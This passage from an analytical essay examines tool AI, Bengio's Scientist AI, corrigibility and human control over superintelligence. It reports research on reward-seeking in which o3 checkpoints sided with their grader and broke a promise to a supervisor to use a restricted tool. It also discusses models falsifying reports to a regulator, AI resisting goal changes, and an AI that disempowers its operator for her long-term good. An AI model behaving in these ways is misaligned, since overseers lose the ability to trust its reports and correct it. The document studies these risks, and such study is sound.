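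Advice is a harder case, because it has an effect only if someone acts on it. Drexler distinguishes two ways of optimizing it. If developers score a hospital planner by how many lives the finished hospital saves, the planner can raise its score by persuading the health board to choose the design it recommends. If they instead score its forecasts of what would happen under each design, persuading the board does not raise its score. This answers Yudkowsky better than Karnofsky did, because it explains how a learned adviser, not just a hand-written program, might avoid optimizing for its influence on the reader. But the second method is easy to get wrong. The board will build only one design, so the developers can check only that design's forecasts against reality. A planner scored only on those forecasts does best when the board picks the design that is easiest to predict. Drexler also expected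 that competition might favour systems whose messages appeal to clients for bad reasons.

He also denied that a collection of services must behave like a single agent. The shops on a street all compete for customers, for example, but the street as a whole has no goal. But he left for further study the question of how to keep such collections from behaving like agents, and he warned that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

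### Building a hospital

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023) and later essays on what he calls agency architectures, Drexler arranged the services somewhat like the departments of a well-run institution. Some systems propose plans and others criticize them. People choose a plan, more systems carry it out as a series of limited tasks, and others review the results. If a regional health board wanted a new hospital, the work might go like this:

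| Stage | What the AI systems do | What the board decides |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Forecast the region's population and illnesses, and point out gaps in the brief | What the hospital is for, what it may cost and which aims come first |
| Proposals | Draw up competing sites and designs | How many proposals it wants and how much they should differ |
| Criticism | Look for errors, hidden costs and people who would lose out | Which objections need an answer before work goes on |
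| Choice | Answer questions and rework the options on request | Which plan to adopt, if any |
| Construction | Order materials, schedule crews and run machines, each within a fixed budget and deadline | How large the budgets are, and whether to allow any overrun |
| Review | Compare the building with the plan | Whether to accept the work, change the plan or stop |

The board makes decisions at every stage, but some stages matter much more than others. Suppose the proposing systems consider ten thousand designs and present five. Nobody on the board will read the other 9,995, so how the systems chose those five may matter more than the final vote. Competing proposers and independent critics help with this problem. A critic might point out that all five designs assume the maternity unit in the next town will close, which a lone planner could have left out of its report. Drexler thought that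 deliberate collusion among such systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. Gaps in information that all the systems share are harder to deal with, because they can occur without collusion. If every system learned from the same hospital records, they may all lack information about people who never reach a hospital.

The construction stage uses agents, such as a system that buys steel without asking the board about each delivery. Its goal is met when the steel arrives, and its budget limits what it can do about a late supplier. Drexler's arrangement can therefore include machines with goals, as long as the goals are small and the limits hold. Setting those limits takes judgement, because with a very tight budget every late delivery goes back to the board, while with a loose one the system might save steel by changing a roof the board thought it had already decided on.

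### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues tried to do without even the small goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it or trying to please people. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

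P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose infections rise on one ward of the new hospital. The world model might give a 60% probability to a fault in the ventilation, 30% to a change in cleaning routines and 10% to chance. A manager asks whether infections will fall if she replaces the air filters. The probability that they will is 80% if the ventilation is at fault and 10% under either of the other theories, so the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 52%. Because the manager can see the theories, she can tell that the 52% reflects doubt about the cause more than about the filters. She might inspect the ventilation before paying for new filters.

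A Scientist AI should not develop goals of its own, because its training would reward it only for how well its theories account for observations. Developers reward chatbots for answers that people like and agents for actions that get results, but a Scientist AI would get no reward for leading the manager to do something. Its objective also has a single best solution, the probabilities that follow from the data and the starting assumptions. A system that reached this solution would have no room to slant an answer towards an outcome it preferred. However, a real network only approximates the solution, and its errors could be largest on the hard questions for which people would want a superhuman system.

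A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, and a system designed only for accuracy has no reason to avoid forecasts like the one that killed the sick man in Yudkowsky's example. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, so that the forecast can't affect the outcome. But a manager usually wants to know what will happen if she acts on the advice, so she has to ask about each possible action separately and compare the answers herself. This is inconvenient, but rather welcome if the aim is to leave decisions with people.

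Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build such a system. It had about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky over the original tool AI idea. The 2025 paper presented a design and a research plan but no working Scientist AI, though Bengio and others had already tested one part of the design. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained language models to sample lines of reasoning in proportion to their probability instead of settling on the highest-scoring one. The method helped models learn tasks such as arithmetic from few examples. This result supports the inference half of the design on small problems, but it is little evidence about whether a machine could build trustworthy theories of a whole society.

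One intended use of a Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Suppose a purchasing agent wants to switch the hospital to a cheaper supplier of anaesthetics, and the guardrail estimates a 3% risk of a dangerous shortage. A 1% threshold would block the switch and a 5% threshold would allow it, so whoever set the threshold decided in advance whether this action, and thousands of others, could go ahead. A goal-free system used this way can make agents safer, but it doesn't return the agents' choices to people.

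### Predictors that imitate agents

Leaving goals out of the training objective may not keep them out of the output. A language model first learns to predict text, most of which was written by people who wanted something. If someone gives it the opening of a blackmail letter, a good continuation contains a threat. The model can write that threat without wanting money, by imitating someone who does, and while it does so its output can be as purposeful as that person's. These imitated goals usually change with the prompt, which makes them less worrying than a fixed goal, but they are still a problem if someone connects the output to a bank account.

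Bengio and colleagues would address this by having the world model treat a text as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than as a pattern to continue. The model would then try to explain the blackmail letter, and would answer a question about it with a probability instead of a threat. But a system that understands blackmailers well enough to explain them could also say what a skilled one would do next. A user who keeps asking that question and acts on the replies has rebuilt an agent, much as Tallinn's master program did. The change of format also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that a planner must search for its answers in ways the user can't see.

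Reinforcement learning, which usually follows training on prediction, gives a stronger reason to doubt that capable systems will stay free of goals. A model makes many attempts at a task, an automated grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Drexler argued in a chapter on the subject that this doesn't create agents that seek reward. The training process uses the reward as a signal to adjust the system, which need not value the reward or even represent it, whereas a dog trained with biscuits wants the biscuits. Drexler was right that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the method itself, but newer experiments suggest that it can develop anyway.

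### Learning to side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests tend to miss this because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that serves the grader produces the same output as one that serves the developers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match.

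The researchers used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Both constructions work equally well. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. The researchers taught the preferences through training instead of stating them in the prompt because capable models may recognize such a statement as a test.

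The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences because of a problem in earlier trials. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, so it started writing comprehensions. A model that learned only about the grader might likewise conclude that users share the grader's preferences, and adopt the grader's style to serve them.

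The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, tended to grow during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the researchers set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against the invented European law. The training had made the model more responsive to its grader, not to authority in general.

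The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at nearly the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. With that belief, the model looked very honest, and a supervisor who saw only those runs would have had no warning of how it would behave once it thought the grading had changed.

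*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes the same pattern in a second honesty test, where the model did badly unless it falsified reports to a regulator. To check its method, the team trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each model sided most with the party it had been trained to please. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a model based on Kimi K2.5 that had a weaker tendency to cheat.

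This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but only on the tasks tested, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. Nearly all of the tasks involved code, where unit tests make the grader easy to notice. The team also couldn't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. That was a course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that this kind of training doesn't automatically increase reward-seeking.

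### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens things a model already does. The developers of the Beam model found, as they explain in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), that behaviour after a stage of imitating example answers helps to predict behaviour after reinforcement learning, though the frequencies can change dramatically. They got better predictions by adding an idea from population genetics, selective advantage. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's attempts, and Ā is the average amount by which those attempts outscore their group on a normalized scale, each batch of training strengthens the behaviour by

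Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour that appears in one attempt in a hundred gets a twentieth of the boost of an equally successful one that appears in one attempt in five. Rare behaviours therefore start slowly and speed up as they spread.

The formula doesn't explain which parts of the training give a behaviour its advantage. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training as measurable quantities. They checked it on several training set-ups and models.

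Variety in the training tasks may be one source of such pressure. Suppose developers run ten thousand attempts, spread evenly over a hundred kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can help in only a hundred attempts. The habit of asking what the grader will check could help in all ten thousand, provided that practice on one task carries over to the next. If the developers use one kind of task for all ten thousand attempts, the trick gets as much practice as the habit, and it may well be quicker to learn.

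*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model of this argument to hypothesize that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The toy model divides attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't, and each approach improves with practice. With a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it scores better from the start or improves much faster. Adding environments helps reward-seeking as long as it scores better on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant, and the relation was nearly linear on logarithmic scales. The toy model assumes that getting better at the task itself does not improve the attempts that reason about reward, which the post calls probably unrealistic. One reader objected that it also leaves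 out how hard either approach is to learn, which could change the result.

Even if varied training favours general strategies, reward-seeking is only one of them. Careful reading and checking arithmetic also help on nearly every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally. It says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers have ways to help well-aligned motives score nearly as well.

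### What this means for systems that only predict

None of these experiments examined a system trained only to predict. They do support part of Bengio's argument, since sensitivity to the grader rose as reinforcement learning continued during the o3 run. A developer who leaves out reinforcement learning avoids one known source of that sensitivity. It is harder to say whether a system could be capable enough without it. Some researchers think it couldn't, because agents have the advantage of learning from the results of what they try.

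Prediction is ambiguous too. A Scientist AI that studies medical records could learn what illnesses patients have or what doctors write down. The two give the same answer when the doctors are right, just as serving the developer and serving the grader look the same when the grader is right. A system that had learned what doctors write down would mislead the hospital's managers about every disease that doctors tend to miss, even though it wouldn't be pursuing a goal or have any reason to hide anything. Treating each record as something that somebody wrote should help, but only if the world model separately and accurately represents what is true.

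Whether Drexler's services would pursue goals of their own depends largely on how companies build them. If a translation system trains only on translation, a general strategy such as reward-seeking has few chances to outperform ordinary translation skill. But adapting one general model to many jobs is usually cheaper, and that model may have had the kind of varied training that favoured reward-seeking in the toy simulations. The systems that propose hospital designs and the systems that criticize them could then be copies of the same model with different instructions. If the model's grader had favoured reports that sound thorough and reassuring, both the proposals and the criticism would sound that way.

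## Why would an intent-aligned superintelligence leave people little to decide?

A machine that secretly serves its grader could take decisions away from people by deceiving them, but Aguirre argued in *Control Inversion* that people would lose control even of a superintelligence that sincerely tries to do what its operator wants. He thinks the gap between people and the machine in speed, complexity and depth of thought would be so wide that control would become impossible or meaningless. He also argues that control sets people against a more capable adversary, and that competition undermines safeguards. Better alignment or better laws might solve those two problems, but they wouldn't close the gap.

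### A chief executive in slow motion

Aguirre illustrates the gap with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her fast-growing company. During an hour's meeting, about two days pass at the company. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, retells the story with weeks passing at the company while the executive sleeps. (Eight hours at that rate comes to almost 17 days.) The staff in this version mean well, but they still find ways around her and transfer as much authority as they can to themselves so that the company no longer has to wait.

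Heads of large companies already can't follow most of what their staff do. In a company of 100,000 people, the staff put in 100,000 hours of work for every hour the chief executive does, a much bigger ratio than the fifty to one in Aguirre's analogy. But they all live at the same speed, so if she takes a day to answer a question, the staff wait one day rather than the fifty they would wait in Aguirre's company. The analogy adds this longer wait, which could lead even loyal staff to stop asking.

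Christiano's aligned shopper, who asks about apples or oranges only when the question is worth the trouble, shows how this could happen without any disloyalty. As a rough formula, the system asks when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is what a wrong guess would cost the operator, and c is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose a purchasing system has a 10% chance of misjudging which supplier its operator would prefer, a mistake would cost her £10,000, and asking costs £200. The question is worth £1,000, so the system asks. A better system with a 1% chance of error wouldn't, because the question is now worth only £100. And if the system worked fifty times faster, so that the same delay cost £10,000, it wouldn't ask even with a 10% chance of error. Intelligence lowers p and speed raises c, so the questions stop as the system improves.

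The formula leaves out the value the operator may place on choosing her suppliers herself, even if she would pick the same ones as the system. If that value is v, the system should ask when p × L + v > c. A system that tries to do what she wants has to count v, and if v is large enough, it would keep asking however well it could guess her choices. The slow-executive story therefore holds only if v is small. Staff who knew that their boss cared more about deciding than about growth would wait for her to wake up. The argument from speed shows that consulting people could mean giving up a lot of growth, but it doesn't show that they would be unwilling to give it up.

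### How many choices could people review?

Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's public services and makes two million choices a day. Suppose also that 1% of these are consequential, in the sense that a reasonable person would want a say in them. That makes 20,000 a day. If reviewers work eight hours on each day that the system runs, and one reviewer is enough for each choice, the figures are these:

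| Time spent on each choice | Choices one person reviews per day | Share of the 20,000 | People needed to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 480 | 2.4% | 42 |
| Ten minutes | 48 | 0.24% | 417 |
| One working day | 1 | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| One working week | 0.2 | 0.001% | 100,000 |

The two million and the 1% are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. On any of these assumptions, one person can review almost nothing, but a mid-sized government office could spend ten minutes on every consequential choice. Ten minutes is too short for a decision to close a maternity unit, and a week seems more reasonable. Spending a week on each choice would take 100,000 reviewers, who would need managers. *Escaping the Management Tax*, a chapter on the cost of hierarchy, calculates that 100,000 employees need 11,111 managers if there is one for every ten people, because the managers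 need managers too. A large country could afford that. But if the system's workload doubled every year, the country would need 3.2 million reviewers after five years.

People also can't read all two million choices to find the 20,000 that matter, so the system itself or another machine has to flag them. If it misses one in ten, 2,000 consequential choices go through every day without anyone knowing they needed review. The choices depend on each other. A reviewer who rejects the closure of a clinic may disrupt a bus timetable, a staffing plan and a building contract that all assumed the clinic would close, and she will soon learn that approving is easier.

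But counting reviewed choices may be the wrong way to measure control. RISE, a Swedish research institute, discusses the trouble people have in following several AI agents at once, and concludes that control means having signals good enough to act on, rather than access to every detail. A minister who sets a maximum waiting time for surgery makes one decision that governs thousands of others, and she can tell from monthly figures whether the system is keeping to it. This is a good objection where such signals exist. Waiting times are easy to put in a monthly report, but whether nurses treat dying patients with kindness is not, and a minister who governs by signals decides little about matters they don't cover.

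### Who fills in the details?

Suppose the minister's whole instruction is "Cut hospital waiting times without raising taxes". Each word she picks from a vocabulary of about 30,000 carries at most 15 bits of information, so her seven words carry at most 105 bits. The system above could produce a plan with a million independent yes-or-no choices in half a day, and specifying that plan takes a million bits. Her instruction therefore settles about one choice in ten thousand. To settle them all, she would have to make a million decisions herself and then write at least 67,000 words, roughly the length of a short novel.

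This exaggerates how much she left open, since the system knows a great deal that she didn't say, such as that she doesn't want to shorten the queue by letting patients die. When it relies on views she really holds, the details still reflect her wishes, much as a good secretary's letters reflect the wishes of an employer who never dictated them.

The minister may also have no view for the system to follow. For example, she may never have thought about whether people who need new hips should wait longer so that people with cataracts can be treated sooner. She would probably form an opinion after a month of talking to patients, but a month with different patients might lead her to a different one. In that case, "what the minister wants" has no single answer. The system can ask her, which brings back the drawbacks of asking, or it can choose among the opinions she might have formed, but intent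 alignment doesn't tell it which to choose. This argument seems sounder to me than the one from speed, because it would also apply to a slow superintelligence.

A vague instruction does little harm when the goal is clear and the details don't matter to the person giving it. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who prompted Claude, Anthropic's AI, to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a recorded series of button presses that finishes the game as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game, and after a couple of days he had a world record. He chose the goal and could leave the button presses to Claude because runs are judged by time alone, but a health service has no single measure like this.

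At the other extreme, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they could prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes this prompt as a version of "handover", the idea that people should entrust the direction of their future to AI. Whoever typed it would leave every other decision to the AI.

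### Options that people can't weigh

Even an operator with unlimited time might not understand her options. The economist Jakub Growiec argued in a January 2026 essay that technology directs the course of civilization because it determines which choices are available. For example, nobody in 1800 could decide how to ration antibiotics. Until now people have done all the inventing, so they have helped determine their own later options. If a superintelligence took over the inventing, it would largely determine what people could choose from, even if it left every choice to them.

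Some of those options might not fit human concepts at all. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses an analogy. He imagines humans who do what ants would want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, and writes seven short memoirs for them. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans keep doing their usual tasks, because nobody has ever asked them to study disease.

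Later memoirs give the humans more freedom. In one, they may study anything but may help the ants only by giving them information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infection, and a fungus destroys the colonies. In another, they may act only in ways that ants would recognize, so they can lead a sick ant away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal. In a third, they may do anything except alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred, so they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, who don't know what a planet is.

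In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans do, and has given up asking the ants themselves. It concludes, after some controversy, that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand spaceships would no longer be much like ants.

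The ants in these stories keep making their own decisions only as long as the humans do little for them. This is awkward for defenders of tool AI too. The humans who may only inform the ants act as a tool, and Conitzer compares them to Bengio's Scientist AI. These humans leave every decision to the ants, but the ants die of something they could have survived.

The strength of this argument depends on whether people would be like ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would understand each subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully, with effort and help. He doubts that a superintelligence would be so limited, partly because humans arrived so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence, and partly because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics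 after a century of trying.

People often choose between options by their consequences, without understanding how the options work. A patient who knows no pharmacology can choose between a drug that causes nausea and one that causes tiredness. Such consequences can be described to people, who have words for most of the things they care about, but not to ants, which have no language for them. The analogy with ants therefore fits best where the consequences themselves are hard to grasp, as with a treatment that would change what its recipients want. Most of what governments decide today isn't like that, but nobody knows how much would be once a superintelligence started inventing things.

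### Choosing the answer by choosing the report

A system that describes consequences in human terms can choose among many accurate descriptions. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to deal with floods by building a wall, moving two hundred houses, or paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood. The system predicts that the council will choose the wall if its report opens with the cost per household, the move if it opens with the deaths in the last flood, and the fields if it opens with fifty years of maintenance bills. The report has to open with something, so by choosing the opening, the system also chooses which decision it expects the council to make, even though the report is accurate and the council votes.

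The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* argues that if a machine can predict people better than they can predict themselves, any choice they face will be predetermined and their control will be an illusion. One commenter replied that choices are predetermined in any deterministic universe, and that a machine might be able to manipulate people without wanting to. Another asked how much "slack" the machine's preferences would have. A machine that ranked every possible outcome would arrange for someone to sip water at 10:04:22 instead of 10:04:25 if that were better by a billionth of a per cent, while one that was indifferent between most outcomes would have no reason to interfere.

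The post treats predicting a choice as if it were selecting it. A woman who knows that her husband will order the fish hasn't ordered it for him. The system selects the council's answer only to the extent that the answer depends on which report the system writes. Suppose the council would choose the wall with a probability of 52% after one fair report and 48% after another. The choice of report then changes the probability by four percentage points, which is too little to dominate the decision. Across 20,000 consequential choices a day, however, shifts of that size would change about 800 outcomes. Experiments on persuasion can measure how large such shifts are in practice.

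An intent-aligned system has no goal of its own to promote through its reports, but it still has to write them. It could pick one of the three versions at random, which would leave the decision to chance. It could show the council all three, which takes longer but reveals whether the councillors have a settled view. If they choose the wall every time, the decision is clearly theirs. If their choice changes with each report, no way of presenting the facts will reveal what they really want, and someone has to decide when they have read enough. A tool that only gives advice has the same problem, because it also has to put something first.

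### Testing the argument premise by premise

The research group AI Impacts sets out a more general version of the argument on its wiki, as a reason to fear an existential catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give AI systems most of the decisions in which competence matters.
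3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, because they can manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

The premise that AI systems will decide better is true of a superintelligence almost by definition, at least for questions such as how to get blood to a hospital in time. The meaning of "better" is less clear when the question is whether to treat the young before the old. A superintelligence would know more of the relevant facts, but its answer could only be more right if there is a right answer. Conitzer treats whether there is one as a central question for aligning such a machine, and philosophers have not settled it.

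An intent-aligned superintelligence could take over decisions without anyone voting for the transfer. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how a superintelligent tier of government could gradually displace the human tier below it just by working well, as its advantage became obvious on one problem after another. A Roman dictator also had exceptional powers, but his advantage was limited and his society could restrain him. Competition between companies or states would add to the pressure to hand decisions over. Superior competence doesn't guarantee that people will do so, since courts still let jurors without legal training decide whether someone goes to prison.

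Some people in the AI industry would welcome handing decisions over to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he rejects it, but Williams doesn't believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know how unwelcome handover is but have nothing better to offer. He considers every other plan he knows of unstable or worse, except not building superintelligence. These are opinions, and Teslo herself says that people who build a technology aren't especially good at predicting its effect on society. But the opinions make it more believable that people would knowingly give decisions away.

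The premise about manipulation no longer holds if the system is intent-aligned and its operator doesn't want it to seize decisions. The system would still influence people through how it presents things, as any adviser does, but that influence is much weaker than manipulation.

The argument then depends mostly on the claim that people lose control if AI systems make most decisions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a reason to doubt this claim. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. People can have this kind of control at several levels, and may keep it at a higher level when they lose it at a lower one. For example, someone who no longer chooses her route to work can still choose where she works.

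Chin and colleagues argue that control requires people to be able to set and reset their goals, and to have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety, and compatible goals among the parts of the system. An aligned superintelligence would supply plenty of that capacity and compatibility. Sensing would be a weak point because people would learn about the world largely from the system's own reports. Resetting goals would be another, because people would need to know when a goal had turned out badly. If both worked, people could stay in control while machines made 99.99% of the decisions.

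Reading "most decisions" as "most important decisions, including which goals to pursue" would rescue the premise, but it would also make the argument circular, because the premise would then assume that people lose control. A better defence is that hardly anyone disputes the highest goals, such as health and prosperity, so people who decided only those would have little left to argue about. Political disagreement is mostly about more specific choices, like those between hips and cataracts, or the wall and the fields. These choices are numerous and important, and a short instruction leaves them open.

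The last premise, that a future without human control would be bad, need not hold for an intent-aligned system. The passenger in a faithful self-driving car arrives where she wanted to go. Growiec would object that control is itself one of the main things people want. The only good future he can see with a superintelligence is one in which it pursues humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But he suspects, though he says he can't prove it, that this volition includes a refusal to give up control, so even a peaceful and prosperous future of this kind might be dystopian.

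Much of Growiec's essay concerns machines that seek power for their own purposes, which intent alignment excludes. If people value control as much as he believes, then v in the formula for asking is very large, and a system that served them faithfully would return decisions to them. The rest of his argument is therefore more a reason to fear a superintelligence that misjudges how much people want to decide than one that judges it correctly.

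### Superior software and ignorant owners

AI Impacts itself raises the most obvious objection, that people don't generally lose power by owning software far better than they are, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code for the machine, makes thousands of choices about where to store each number, and programmers are glad not to make them. The same is now true of larger pieces of work. Mowshowitz answers complaints about surrendering decisions to AI by pointing to his own coding session, in which Claude is making some of the decisions as he writes.

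This evidence counts against any claim that delegating to a superior machine is disempowering in itself. But it comes mainly from work where the owner knows what a good result looks like and doesn't care how the machine gets there. A programmer can run the program to see whether it works, but the minister can't run her health service twice to compare shorter waits for hip surgery with shorter waits for cataract surgery. She may also care a great deal about how the system shortened the waits.

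Rulers and owners are a closer comparison, because they have always directed work they don't understand. A queen who couldn't build a rowing boat could order a fleet. She could have one admiral check another, dismiss the one who failed her, and take a week to think, since her admirals needed weeks too. The operator of a superintelligence could have a second one check it, but she would have trouble judging between them, and a week would be a very long time for both systems. So the comparison is better evidence that she could set broad aims than that she could supervise the work.

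It also shows less about people in general than it seems to. In the company with 100,000 employees and 11,111 managers, the owner settles very few questions, but other people settle the rest. If she replaced them all with a superintelligence that obeyed her just as well, her own position would hardly change, but the other 111,111 people would lose every decision they made at work. Vague orders have always left the details to whoever carries them out, and until recently that was nearly always another person.

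AI Impacts also quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared people training a superhuman AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. She worried that he couldn't tell which applicants had his interests at heart. Even if he chose perfectly, he would decide almost nothing about the company for ten years. That is reasonable for a child, who will take over when he grows up. But the operators of a superintelligence would already be adults, and they would never catch up with it unless they found a way to enhance their own minds.

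## Could a superintelligence be built to leave decisions with people?

An operator who can never catch up with her superintelligence might still make the decisions she cares about, as long as she wants to make them and the system does what she wants. Suppose the minister who asked for shorter hospital waits also wants to choose for herself between hip patients and cataract patients. A system that made the choice for her would have misjudged her wishes, and a more intelligent system should misjudge them less often. On this view, a system that is meant to follow her wishes but takes over decisions she wants to make is imperfectly aligned, and better alignment would fix the problem.

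The reply works only if "what she wants" covers how the system behaves as well as how things turn out. Christiano once imagined giving an AI an indirect definition of his long-term values, which it then pursued effectively. It would probably disempower him in the short term so that it could expand faster and keep him safer. He called such an AI aligned but not corrigible. Similarly, a trustee might keep an heir out of the family business for thirty years so that the heir ends up richer and happier. The heir might even come to agree with that choice without ever having run the business.

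### Corrigibility

Researchers often use "corrigibility" for narrow behaviour such as respecting an off-switch. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) used the word as broadly as he could. He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI was doing, make better decisions, and remain in effective control of his resources.

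He hoped to get this from what he called an act-based agent, which considers what its overseer would prefer it to do now. One version predicts how happy the overseer would say she'd be with each action it might take, if it asked her. When she presses the off button, the agent turns off because she prefers that, so its designers don't need a delicate balance of incentives to make it comply. If she would object to losing a decision, that counts against any action that would take the decision from her.

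Christiano thought this design would tolerate errors. An agent can predict that a woman dislikes lies, or that she wants a robot to stop when she presses the button, without an accurate model of her preferences. If the agent is slightly wrong about what she wants, it can still recognize that she would like the mistake corrected, so it would help build successors that understand her better. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. The trustee, by contrast, accepts correction only when it serves the heir's long-term values as he understands them, so a small misunderstanding can turn the two into adversaries.

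Christiano granted that if machines have to learn corrigibility, they may not learn it reliably. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level. The researcher Max Harms would make corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. According to a summary of his interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, essentially no empirical work has followed.

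Even if it worked perfectly, an act-based agent would leave people only the decisions they preferred to make at the time. The minister may firmly believe that elected politicians should decide who waits longest, yet prefer at six on a Friday evening to let the system decide. Many website visitors similarly click whichever button dismisses a question about cookies. An agent that followed the minister's short-term preferences would make the decision for her, but if it overrode them for the sake of her principles, it would be acting a little like the trustee. She could avoid the dilemma by telling the system beforehand which decisions to bring her, however tired she is.

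### Doing what the operator says

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) argued that developers would probably make following instructions the central goal of the first general AI, and that this was better than giving it human values. Herd's system would learn only what people mean by what they say, and would check with them before doing anything consequential. Its designers wouldn't have to solve ethics before they switched it on. They could order it to stop, to tell the truth about itself, or to explain how it would interpret a command. Herd opposed giving it the goal of being helpful, because it would then have to decide for itself what "helpful" meant.

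Herd's model for the AI was a good employee. Even if she is quite certain that her boss badly wants a holiday, she doesn't arrange cover for a month without asking, because he would probably dislike having that decision made for him. If he tells her to set up a European division, she brings him the possible plans, since each one opens some opportunities and closes others. Christiano's shopper asks mainly because he may be wrong about the fruit, but Herd's employee asks even though she may be right about the holiday. Her approach is much closer to what people would need if they wanted to keep making their own decisions.

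Herd's case depends on a fairly slow transition. He conceded that keeping a person involved sounds unworkable when machines think millions of times faster than people. But he expected months or years between near-human and superhuman AI, during which people could supervise at an increasingly high level. His proposal is therefore better suited to the transition to superintelligence than to the time after it arrives.

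A year later, Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, thought the approach more likely to be what developers would choose, but harder than he had believed. An AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to block the next one, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody changes its goal. Herd's patch was a ranked list of standing orders:

1. Shut down if told to.
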